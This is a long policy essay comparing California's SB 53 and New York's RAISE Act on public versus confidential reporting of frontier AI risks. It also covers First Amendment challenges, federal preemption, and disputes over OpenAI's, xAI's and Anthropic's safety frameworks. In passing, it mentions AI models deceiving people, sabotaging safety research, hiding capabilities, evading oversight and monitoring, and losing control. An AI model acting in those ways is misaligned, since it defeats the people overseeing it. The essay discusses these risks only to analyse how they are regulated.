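Supporters of SB 53 often defend it as "evidence-generating policy", a law that produces information to base later laws on. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's three sponsoring groups, used the phrase in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), explaining that with AI "we don't really know what the harms are going to be".

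If disclosure is meant to help people decide whether they need stricter laws, those people should be able to see the evidence. OES can send incident reports to legislators, but the voters who choose those legislators can't see them. Voters also disagree about the technology. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited.

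Newsom wants lawmakers to act on AI safety within weeks, but OES does not have to begin its annual summaries until 2027. A Californian who wants to know whether the present rules are working can't find out from the state how many incidents companies have reported. Even a published count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the models behaved well, that the definition of an incident is too narrow or that companies are not reporting.

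The sponsors of New York's law argued for it in terms of power. *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a New York State Senate press release from the day Governor Hochul signed the Act, quotes Assemblymember Alex Bores as saying that "we should be in charge of the future, not a handful of AI giants". He and Senator Andrew Gounardes claimed three advantages over California's law on disclosure: more detailed safety plans, wider access to incident reports and a published annual report on AI safety. The current text gives the public less than this suggests, because the wider access is for other government bodies and the Act does not expressly require the office to publish its annual report.

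### The evidence from tobacco and oil

Bommasani and colleagues rest much of their case on two industries that knew more about their products' dangers than they admitted.

By the early 1950s, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1954, cigarette manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while research they privately funded supported the link. "Doubt is our product," one tobacco executive wrote. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet that smoking might be hazardous. The companies had lobbied for this mild wording and against stronger proposals, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. Much of what they knew emerged only through lawsuits. In 1998, the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240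 billion over the first 25 years.

The oil industry's record is similar. In 1968, a study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In 1980, the institute published a booklet that promoted more fossil fuel use and played down the climate risk, six months after an engineer had told its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

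Both cases show that a company that privately knows of a danger may tell the public something different when it has money at stake. The report does not attribute the same motives to AI companies. Some commenters on the draft still thought the comparison was unfair, because AI companies already publish safety reports and frameworks voluntarily.

A bigger weakness is that neither industry had to publish its research, so neither case tests whether such a rule would have worked. Independent scientists had reached similar conclusions and published them, so the public did not lack the basic facts. Publication would have added an admission from the companies themselves. A manufacturer that had published its own study could hardly have paid for advertisements casting doubt on the same finding. This is a good argument for making AI companies publish their test results as well as their policies, and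 for the ban on misleading statements.

The report also describes pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as successes. None is mainly a disclosure rule, since officials themselves evaluate the safety of pesticides and the other two set requirements for the product. The history therefore supports publication as a safeguard against concealment, but it gives little reason to expect publication alone to make a product safe. Bommasani and colleagues call transparency "necessary but insufficient" and also ask for independent verification.

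### What the California Report would keep confidential

The report accepts that incident reports can be confidential where they contain proprietary information. It recommends that developers disclose specific vulnerabilities first to whoever can fix them, and argues that they can give sensitive commercial information to the government "at little risk" if officials keep it secure. Companies had already made similar commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where they promised public transparency, with further detail for trusted parties such as their home governments.

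The trade groups that opposed SB 53 misread the report when they told the Assembly committee that it "warns against this level of disclosure", meaning the quarterly internal-use summaries. The passage they quoted is about how to disclose vulnerabilities more widely, and the next passage supports giving sensitive information to officials.

The report also does not clearly support making internal-use assessments public. Bommasani and colleagues want oversight of models that companies use internally, and they compare it to biosecurity rules, which cover laboratory research whether or not anyone releases the results. But they discuss policymakers' access to the evidence and do not specifically ask companies to publish it.

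The two-channel design is therefore close to what the report proposed, but the laws omit parts of that proposal. The report suggested letting agencies pass anonymised findings from incident reports to other developers. SB 53 does not include developers among the permitted recipients, so a company whose model has the flaw behind a reported incident might learn of it only from an annual summary. The report also called for independent assessment, and Winshell criticised the final version of SB 53 for leaving out third-party audits of safety plans.

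Another criticism is that the laws collect too little. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, warned that SB 53's high bar for reporting incidents might make it harder for governments to deal with future harms. As a lead writer of the California Report, Singer is a friendly critic. The high bar also limits what more publication could achieve, because the state can't publish reports it never receives.

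The case for publication is strongest for the terms on which outside evaluators work. The report calls it "crucial" for the public to know how much time and access an evaluator had, whether the developer paid for the work, and whether it restricted what the evaluator could disclose. Lawmakers cut items of this kind from SB 53 in September 2025, and restoring them seems unlikely to harm anyone. Learning that an evaluator had three days with a model would not help an attacker and would help a competitor very little.

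### Would published documents be only public relations?

Some scholars use the term "transparency washing" for disclosure that takes the place of real change. A company could publish a 200-page system card and run its business as before. Readers might even be worse off, because, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge, people may assume a model is safe simply because a test was published.

Supporters of publication reply that, with clear standards and a plan for using the information, public documents make accountability more likely because journalists, researchers, campaigners and governments can all work from them. Neither law meets these conditions well, since the documents have no common format and no official has to read them. The report mentions an earlier New York rule on AI that led to "widespread null compliance" because companies decided for themselves whether it applied to them.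 Frontier developers also judge for themselves whether they cross the computing threshold.

A better reply is that confidential reporting does not prevent empty documents. A company can formally comply by sending OES an empty summary, just as it can by publishing one, and far fewer people are in a position to complain. The risk of empty documents is a reason to require better ones, whether they are published or confidential.

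### Would companies write less?

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a rule meant to inform the public could make companies' documents less informative than the ones they used to publish voluntarily. Any specific sentence in a public document can become evidence in a lawsuit or the basis of a news story, so a company's lawyers have reason to cut it.

Supporters can reply that companies were always free to stop disclosing voluntarily, as Anthropic warned when it backed the bill. Anthropic had an interest in the bill passing, because it would make rivals publish what Anthropic already published. Its point is still plausible, since a company that stops publishing avoids embarrassment that its competitors still risk.

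Bommasani and colleagues also argue that a developer whose good safety practices are published and independently verified should face less risk from lawsuits than one whose practices are unknown. That may be true, but companies can't count on this protection while neither California nor New York requires the verification.

These replies show that a publication rule is probably better than none, but not that companies will write candidly under it. The objection is strongest against requirements to describe or summarise, which a company can satisfy in very few words, and much weaker against requirements to state a particular fact. A developer can shorten its account of an evaluation, but it can't leave out how many days the evaluator had if the law requires that number.

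## The case for reporting to officials in confidence

A company's lawyers have reason to cut from a public report anything that a rival, a plaintiff or a reporter could use. The case for confidential reporting is that officials need much of that information. Some of it would help an attacker, some would embarrass the company, and some consists of warnings that may turn out to be wrong.

### Details that would help attackers

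When a company finds a way around its own model's safeguards, officials need to know which model is affected, how the method works, how often it succeeds and whether the company has fixed the problem in order to judge the danger. An attacker would want the same facts. Redacting them from a published document hides them from officials too, since neither state gives its officials a right to the full text. A confidential report can give officials all of these facts without making them public.

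Facts that look harmless can also help attackers. If a company announces that one of its internal models ran unmonitored for a month, a foreign intelligence service learns whose systems to try to break into first.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, took this argument further in a letter opposing SB 53, which is quoted in an analysis prepared for the Senate's final vote. The association argued that even the published explanation of a redaction could expose vulnerabilities or business strategy, and that attackers could exploit "disclosed model weaknesses or mitigation gaps". The letter was about an earlier draft. The enacted law requires a company to explain a redaction only as far as it safely can, which addresses most of this objection.

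But the need for secrecy often ends. Security researchers commonly tell a software company about a flaw in private and publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides for publishing confidential reports after a set period. The danger from attackers is a good reason to withhold technical details that attackers could still use, but a poor reason to withhold the date of an incident or to keep a report secret decades after the company retired the model.

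### Franker reports

After an incident, a company might publish, "We identified a problem with our monitoring and have resolved it." The same company might tell officials in confidence, "We think the model learned this behaviour in training. We are not sure the fix works, and two of our engineers believe it does not." The second version is much more useful to an official, but if it were published, a plaintiff's lawyer could use it too.

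The Chamber of Progress complained that publication raises "legal and reputational risks associated with even speculative harms". The easiest way for a company to avoid those risks is not to look for the harms. The duty to summarise internal-use risks applies only to assessments a company has made, so a cautious company might test less if the summaries were public. Confidential reporting reduces this incentive to avoid testing.

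A company still takes a legal risk by being frank in a confidential report. Neither law expressly bars officials from using a report against the company that filed it, and plaintiffs could demand the company's own copy. A careful lawyer will therefore edit the confidential version as well. The record of industries such as aviation, which have used confidential reporting for decades, can help show whether it produces fuller reports in practice.

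### Warnings too uncertain to publish

A company's monitoring software might flag 20 suspicious episodes a year, of which one is real deception by a model. If the company published all 20, readers would see 19 false alarms and might stop paying attention before the real one. An official who received the same reports in confidence could ask the company for the logs and wait for an answer before alarming anyone.

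Officials can also compare reports from different companies. Two developers might each notice a weak sign of the same problem after adopting the same training method. Neither would know what the other had noticed, but an official who had read both reports could ask whether the method was the cause.

A false alarm does much less damage when only officials see it, so developers can report a risk in confidence before they are sure of it. The state laws make little use of this advantage, because three of the four kinds of incident become reportable only after harm has occurred. The quarterly internal-use summaries come closer to an early warning. People who favour confidentiality for this reason should want lower reporting thresholds than either state has set.

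### Who makes the argument

Eight business groups were on record against SB 53 in September 2025, among them TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Business Software Alliance. Their complaints about publication imply a case for confidential reporting, but they did not make it consistently. A joint letter signed by three of the groups also objected to the quarterly internal-use summaries, which are confidential. Concerns about trade secrets and attackers can't fully explain that objection, and cost and fear of enforcement explain it better.

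AI developers have taken different positions. Anthropic supported the bill, which included both channels, and OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. Some advocates of light regulation support publication. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also accepts some confidentiality, so most of the serious disagreement is about which facts to publish and which to report in confidence.

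### Constitutional objections to compelled publication

Companies can also argue that the state has no right to make them publish. The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people, including companies, to speak.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied that limit to a state law on social media. The law required large platforms to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and the attorney general had to post the reports online. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies express views on contested subjects and the state could have pursued transparency by narrower means. California agreed in a February 2025 settlement not to enforce the provisions.

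A developer could argue that SB 53 also demands opinions on a contested subject. The Chamber of Progress called the risk of a model evading human control "highly abstract", and some researchers doubt that it is real. The state can reasonably answer that SB 53 requires a company to describe its own tests and procedures, and that a company that thinks a risk is remote can say so.

Confidentiality weakens the speech objection but does not remove it. Less than three weeks before *X Corp.*, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a California rule that made online businesses assess the risks their services posed to children and share the assessments with the attorney general on request, even though the law kept them confidential. The court objected that the rule enlisted companies to judge and restrict lawful content on the state's behalf. That reasoning fits internal-use summaries poorly,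 because they concern whether a model can build weapons or escape monitoring, and filing one does not push a company to suppress anyone's speech.

The second objection is that forced disclosure can take a company's property. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, a separate law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), xAI argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to disclose trade secrets, which takes its property without compensation. xAI also claims that the law compels speech.

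In March 2026, a federal district judge refused to block the law while the case continues. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the judge found the property claim too abstract because xAI had to show that the information it would have to disclose was a trade secret. According to AI Law Wiki's *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026* (2026), the judge thought the law would probably survive the speech claim under intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test than the one the Ninth Circuit used in *X Corp.*

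xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

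Even if xAI wins, the ruling would threaten SB 53's publication requirements less than AB 2013's, because SB 53, unlike AB 2013, lets companies redact trade secrets. The ruling would hardly affect confidential reports, because a trade secret keeps its value when only a few officials read it and they keep it secret.

A promise of confidentiality can, however, limit what the state discloses later. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency's disclosure of a pesticide maker's trade secrets could be a taking that required compensation if the company had submitted them under a statutory guarantee of confidentiality. If California decided in 2030 to publish old incident reports, companies could make the same argument about any trade secrets in them. Lawmakers can open future reports to the public more easily than past ones.

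### One federal channel instead of several state ones

Some people who accept confidential reporting think the reports should go to the federal government. A developer may have to report the same incident to California and New York under different deadlines, and other states may add their own. Each new state office would also hold another copy of the report's dangerous details. Federal agencies can respond in every state and have the classified knowledge needed to judge some of these dangers, particularly those involving nuclear weapons. Both state laws partly allow for this change by letting officials accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own.

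The Trump administration wants fewer state AI rules altogether. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* explains that the government could argue that the Act compels speech, or that New York's standards in effect control how developers manage their models everywhere and so burden interstate commerce. The commerce argument would apply to confidential reports as much as to public ones, since a company has to meet the deadline whoever reads the filing.

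An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the administration has mostly relied on pressure since then:

- In February 2026, the White House told a Utah senator that a bill there was "unfixable". The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office, and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).
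- The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, which the state replaced in May with a weaker one before any court had ruled.
- On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported.

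On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a broader Super Intelligence Task Force, which takes over the earlier group's staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no federal suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Congress could override both laws. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets of the clause that limits state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The bill would keep both public disclosure and confidential reporting, but its confidential channel would be stronger than either state's. The table compares them, using the summary from Trahan's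 office, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and a summary by PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation.

| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | One office in each state | A new under secretary of commerce, and any state attorney general who opts in |
| Theft of weights that injures nobody | No report required | Report required |
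| Loss of control that injures nobody | No report required | Report required |
| Unredacted copies for the regulator | No general right, though New York's office may be able to require some by rule | Yes |
| Maximum fine for a disclosure violation | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | $1 million per violation per day |

Unlike the state laws, the bill would therefore give companies one national system in exchange for telling officials about more incidents and showing them more of the evidence.

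The part of the bill that overrides state law is changing. On 19 November, Trahan's office released a new outline that calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text was not yet public. A floor would be hard to apply to disclosure. If a state required companies to publish their incident reports, supporters of the rule would call it more protective, and companies would say it helped attackers.

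As of 9 September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed no action on the bill since the House sent it to two committees in July. The bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what AI legislation the party will pursue.

The technology industry still wants a single standard. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed SB 53, argued for one that companies could follow in all 50 states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that the association assumes would come from faster adoption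 of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it can't be used to work out the cost of filing an incident report twice.

Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told the same panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he opposed the three-year freeze on state laws that Obernolte and Trahan proposed in a June draft, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

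### If the regulator does nothing

A confidential channel works only if someone competent reads the reports and acts on them. Officials who deal with the same few companies may come to depend on those companies for explanations, or hope to work for them. Their agencies may also lack staff. A draft of SB 53 would have sent incident reports to the attorney general. California's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight people and about $2 million a year to review the reports, investigate and enforce the law, and it had no spare money for this.

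OES would probably have more trouble judging internal-use summaries than handling the number of them. If five large developers each filed one every quarter, OES would receive 20 a year. But the people who can tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one can earn far more at the companies that write the summaries. If OES misjudged or ignored a summary, nobody outside would know.

Defenders of confidentiality can reply that the alternative to a report only officials read is often no report at all. A regulator that misses half the warnings it receives still catches more than the public would if companies never wrote them down. This reply is persuasive only if confidential reports are fuller than public ones. It also sets a low standard, since a neglected report can give false comfort to lawmakers who assume someone has read it.

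A better reply is that the state can keep a report secret and still disclose how it handled the report. OES could publish how many reports it received, how long it took to review each one and how often it asked for more information. None of that would help an attacker. With so few companies, the counts might help someone guess which one had reported, but the company's technical details would stay private. Neither law requires officials to publish these figures, and a legislature could add the requirement without changing the exemptions.

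Confidential reports can also go to more than one institution. The FRONTIER Act would make the very largest developers hire licensed outside verifiers, who could see unredacted material at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend use of the model. Congress would receive a copy of every such order and a yearly report from its own auditors on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. Under current state laws, an official who reads an alarming summary can't order the company to stop using the model.

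Having several readers is also the main argument against sending reports only to the federal government. An administration that wanted to avoid slowing the industry could leave them unread, and if Congress had abolished the state channels, no other government office would have a copy. The option for state attorneys general to receive the reports would guard against that if enough attorneys general used it and had staff who could understand the reports.

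## Have outsiders been able to use the published documents?

By early December 2026, SB 53's publication rules had been in force for eleven months. Supporters of publication expect campaigners, researchers and journalists to check what companies write, and some have. One watchdog group read OpenAI's public documents and found an apparent breach, and a comparison of the two versions of xAI's framework shows that the company removed its numerical safety limits. Outsiders could not establish whether either company had broken the law.

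### What the companies published

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic described a tiered system for judging how dangerous a model's capabilities are. The system covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control.

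xAI (2025) last updated its first SB 53 framework on 30 December, two days before the law took effect. It replaced or supplemented that text with a second version, xAI (2026), which took effect on 30 June.

OpenAI took longer to publish a document written for the new laws. OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has 20 numbered pages, on 28 May, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. Until then, its main public safety document was the Preparedness Framework, an older policy that defines dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require.

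| Framework | Date | Danger thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | Tiers of capability |
| xAI, first version | 30 December 2025 | Two numerical limits |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Three tiers, described in words, for each of three risks |
| xAI, second version | 30 June 2026 | A mention of tiers, but no list of them |

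OpenAI's tiers give readers a fair idea of what worries the company. A model reaches the middle tier for weapons if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 could. OpenAI says it has decided in advance which test scores suggest that a model may have reached a new tier, but it does not publish those scores or list the safeguards for each tier. It says only that it tailors safeguards to a model's capability and release.

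The companies also differ in how much they reveal about outside help, one of the ten subjects a framework must cover. In December, xAI named four organisations that had helped it identify the critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon: SecureBio, NIST, RAND and EBRC. OpenAI says that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, which doesn't commit it to doing so. Both statements probably satisfy a law that only requires a company to describe its approach.

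OpenAI presents one document as both its frontier AI framework under California's law and the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework under the EU's Code of Practice. EU officials are entitled to the unredacted framework, so they should have a text that California officials do not. Readers who have only the public document can't tell whether the separate text adds much.

None of the three frameworks from OpenAI and xAI contains a passage marked as redacted. Three documents from two companies are too few to show what the whole industry does, but the lack of redactions is consistent with the incentive to leave details out instead of redacting them. OpenAI left out its predetermined test scores, and xAI left out the questions in its private biology and chemistry test. In its December framework, xAI reserved the right to redact its publications to protect public safety, national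 security and its intellectual property, but it apparently didn't need to.

### Studies that compare the documents

Researchers have compared frameworks mainly by checking which subjects they cover. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* looked at 12 published policies, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards. The policies from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not. Eleven of the 12 described measures to protect model weights.

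The comparison includes an earlier xAI policy, so it describes the field before companies wrote frameworks for SB 53. It does not show which documents Google and Meta now treat as legally binding. It also counts a precise threshold and a vague one equally. METR acknowledges that some of the policies differ substantially, and it singled out xAI and a smaller developer, Magic, for relying heavily on numerical tests.

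Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 itself against ten principles, including safety, accountability and data stewardship, using a four-level rubric. It found only partial or vague alignment. Its main criticism was that SB 53 produces "disclosure of intent" when the principles call for verified compliance. A disclosure law was bound to score badly on that test, but the criticism describes the frameworks well, since they mostly state what a company plans to do.

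Neither study measured whether companies' documents became more informative after SB 53 took effect, or whether companies did what they had written. Measuring whether SB 53 improved disclosure would require 2026 scores to compare with those of the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

### How xAI's framework changed in six months

In December 2025, xAI set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. On an internal test, the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. On MASK, a published honesty test, it had to be dishonest less than half the time. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

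Outsiders could check only the MASK limit. Anyone with access to xAI's Grok models could run the test, and a dishonesty rate of 60% would have suggested that xAI had missed its own target. The other limit depended on questions that only xAI and its partners had seen, so the public would have had to rely on whatever score xAI released.

Even the MASK limit was weak, because a model that lied 49% of the time would have met it. xAI also wrote that the expected benefits of some releases might outweigh the risks a benchmark identified, so it could have argued that releasing a model that failed the test was consistent with its framework.

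The June version contains neither limit. It also drops the names of the benchmarks and outside partners, and a detailed list of the steps in making a biological or chemical weapon that xAI's models should not help with. It no longer has a sentence about reviewing, before xAI uses a model widely inside the company, the risk that the model will evade oversight. xAI did add a full risk assessment at least once a year and a commitment to report incidents to the authorities by the legal deadlines, which it already had to meet.

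Readers can also see that xAI changed its account of cyber risk. In December, it reported that independent testers had found its models less capable than a human professional at realistic hacking tasks, and that it therefore relied on its basic policy of training models to refuse criminal requests. In June, it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help in planning and carrying out cyberattacks, and described stricter testing and monitoring. A customer or investor could learn from that comparison without technical expertise.

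Several sentences in xAI's June version also appear in OpenAI's framework, which came out a month earlier, with only the company's name changed. They include a passage on how to judge the risk that remains after safeguards. Both companies write that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI lists tiers for three of its four risk categories, but xAI lists none. The companies may have drawn on a common template, or xAI may have borrowed OpenAI's wording and kept its own tiers private. Readers can't tell what xAI's tiers are or whether it has any.

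Removing the numerical limits was very probably a material change, which would oblige xAI to publish a justification within 30 days. The June document has no changelog and gives no reason for the removal, though xAI may have published its reasons separately, as the law allows. The December version may also still apply in California, since the June one never mentions SB 53 and takes much of its vocabulary from the EU code. If so, the limits still bind xAI there, and someone who read only the June document would not know it.

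The comparison is possible only because the December text is still available. The laws require a company to publish its new framework, but not to keep the old one online or mark what has changed.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, has checked companies against their own public statements since before SB 53. In May 2025, it pointed out that xAI had missed its self-imposed deadline of 10 May for a final safety framework (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). The missed deadline was easy to confirm, but the group's February 2026 complaint against OpenAI was harder to settle because it depended on the meaning of a rule.

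OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that this was its first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but took the precaution because it could not rule that out.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. These safeguards are meant to stop the model itself from going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that it was activating the safeguards associated with the High level, but the system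 it described was for stopping "threat actors", or people who would misuse the model, which is a different danger.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. The company said the extra safeguards were required only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

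OpenAI's reading has a sensible basis, because a model that can't pursue a plan for long without human help has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But OpenAI wrote the framework, and it explained the condition only when it released a model that would otherwise have needed the safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, said he had read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

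OpenAI's evidence about autonomy could also be challenged. A spokesperson said the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

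The public statements show that OpenAI assumed the higher level for hacking because it could not rule it out. For autonomy, it accepted that its tests had not shown the ability, although it knew the tests were only proxies. Treating autonomy the same way as hacking would have meant applying the disputed safeguards.

If the condition about autonomy was new, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a revised framework with a justification, and a note in a safety report might not have been enough. If the condition had always been part of the framework, OpenAI had nothing to change. To tell which is true, outsiders would probably need the drafts and internal messages of the people who wrote the condition, which they can't demand.

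The California Attorney General's Office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. This policy is normal for a prosecutor, but it means a group that files a well-supported complaint may never learn whether anyone examined it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little of companies. Nolan's article mentions possible fines in the millions, but the state would have to prove more than one violation to get fines that large.

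In Nolan's account, OpenAI argued about what the Preparedness Framework meant but did not dispute that SB 53 made it binding. A similar complaint would now face an extra obstacle, because since May OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the law. It describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which it says sometimes goes beyond legal requirements. The new document has no specific counterpart to the disputed rule, but it includes a general commitment not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above the level OpenAI considers acceptable.

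Nothing shows that OpenAI wrote the new framework in response to the complaint, and the need to comply with the EU code is enough to explain a separate document. But the text that clearly binds the company is now harder to test than the text the Midas Project used. Together with xAI's removal of its numerical limits, this is some evidence that legal liability makes companies write less definite promises.

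### Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy

In December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that its Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework under the law. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, would remain a voluntary statement of what it considered best practice.

The two documents cover some of the same subjects, but not all. In a summary of its commitments, Anthropic lists chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research among the subjects of the policy's thresholds. It lists cyberattacks and harmful manipulation under the compliance framework. A reader who wants to know how Anthropic would respond to a model that can do its own AI research therefore has to consult the voluntary policy.

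Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The new version added recurring risk reports, review by outside experts and a public roadmap for safety work, according to the news article *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

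SB 53's rule on published justifications probably did not apply to this change, because Anthropic had named a different document as its framework. But the rule arguably did apply, because the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", whatever the company calls it. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the policy as the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, which comes close to the legal definition.

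Anthropic would reply that the law requires a developer to publish and follow one framework, and that it has done so. If additional safety policies became binding, companies would have a strong reason to stop publishing them. Anthropic's position seems stronger, but the uncertainty matters to any company that keeps a second safety policy.

When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments later. Two months later, Anthropic dropped one of its own commitments, and the law probably did not require it to explain why. The rule would clearly apply only if Anthropic made a material change to the compliance framework. Anthropic published the new policy with a changelog going back to the first version in September 2023, and reporters noticed the missing pledge. The public learned of the change through this voluntary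 practice, so the episode does not show that the legal rule works.

Readers can miss changes to a policy even when the developer voluntarily publishes a changelog. In 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared earlier versions of Anthropic's policy and argued that the company might have abandoned an early promise about its fourth AI safety level, one of the policy's tiers. Anthropic's version-history page did not explicitly highlight the change, but a marked-up copy linked from that page discussed it, as the article later acknowledged.

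### What outsiders could and could not check

Outsiders' checks succeeded only where a company had written something definite. The Midas Project could check whether xAI met a date it had set. It could also compare OpenAI's cybersecurity classification with the safeguards attached to it, because OpenAI had published both. Until at least June, a researcher with access to Grok could have tested xAI's honesty limit. Comparing versions of a document also worked, although this shows only what a company has stopped promising and seldom why.

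Outsiders could not check whether a company had done what its documents said. For example, OpenAI's framework summarises its plan for responding to AI safety incidents, but the public can't read the plan or see whether staff follow it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex case fits that prediction, since a campaign group made the allegation and a news story brought it wider attention.

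Outsiders also can't always tell whether the law applies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded SB 53's computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. A company accused of violating its framework could therefore argue that the model was never a frontier model.

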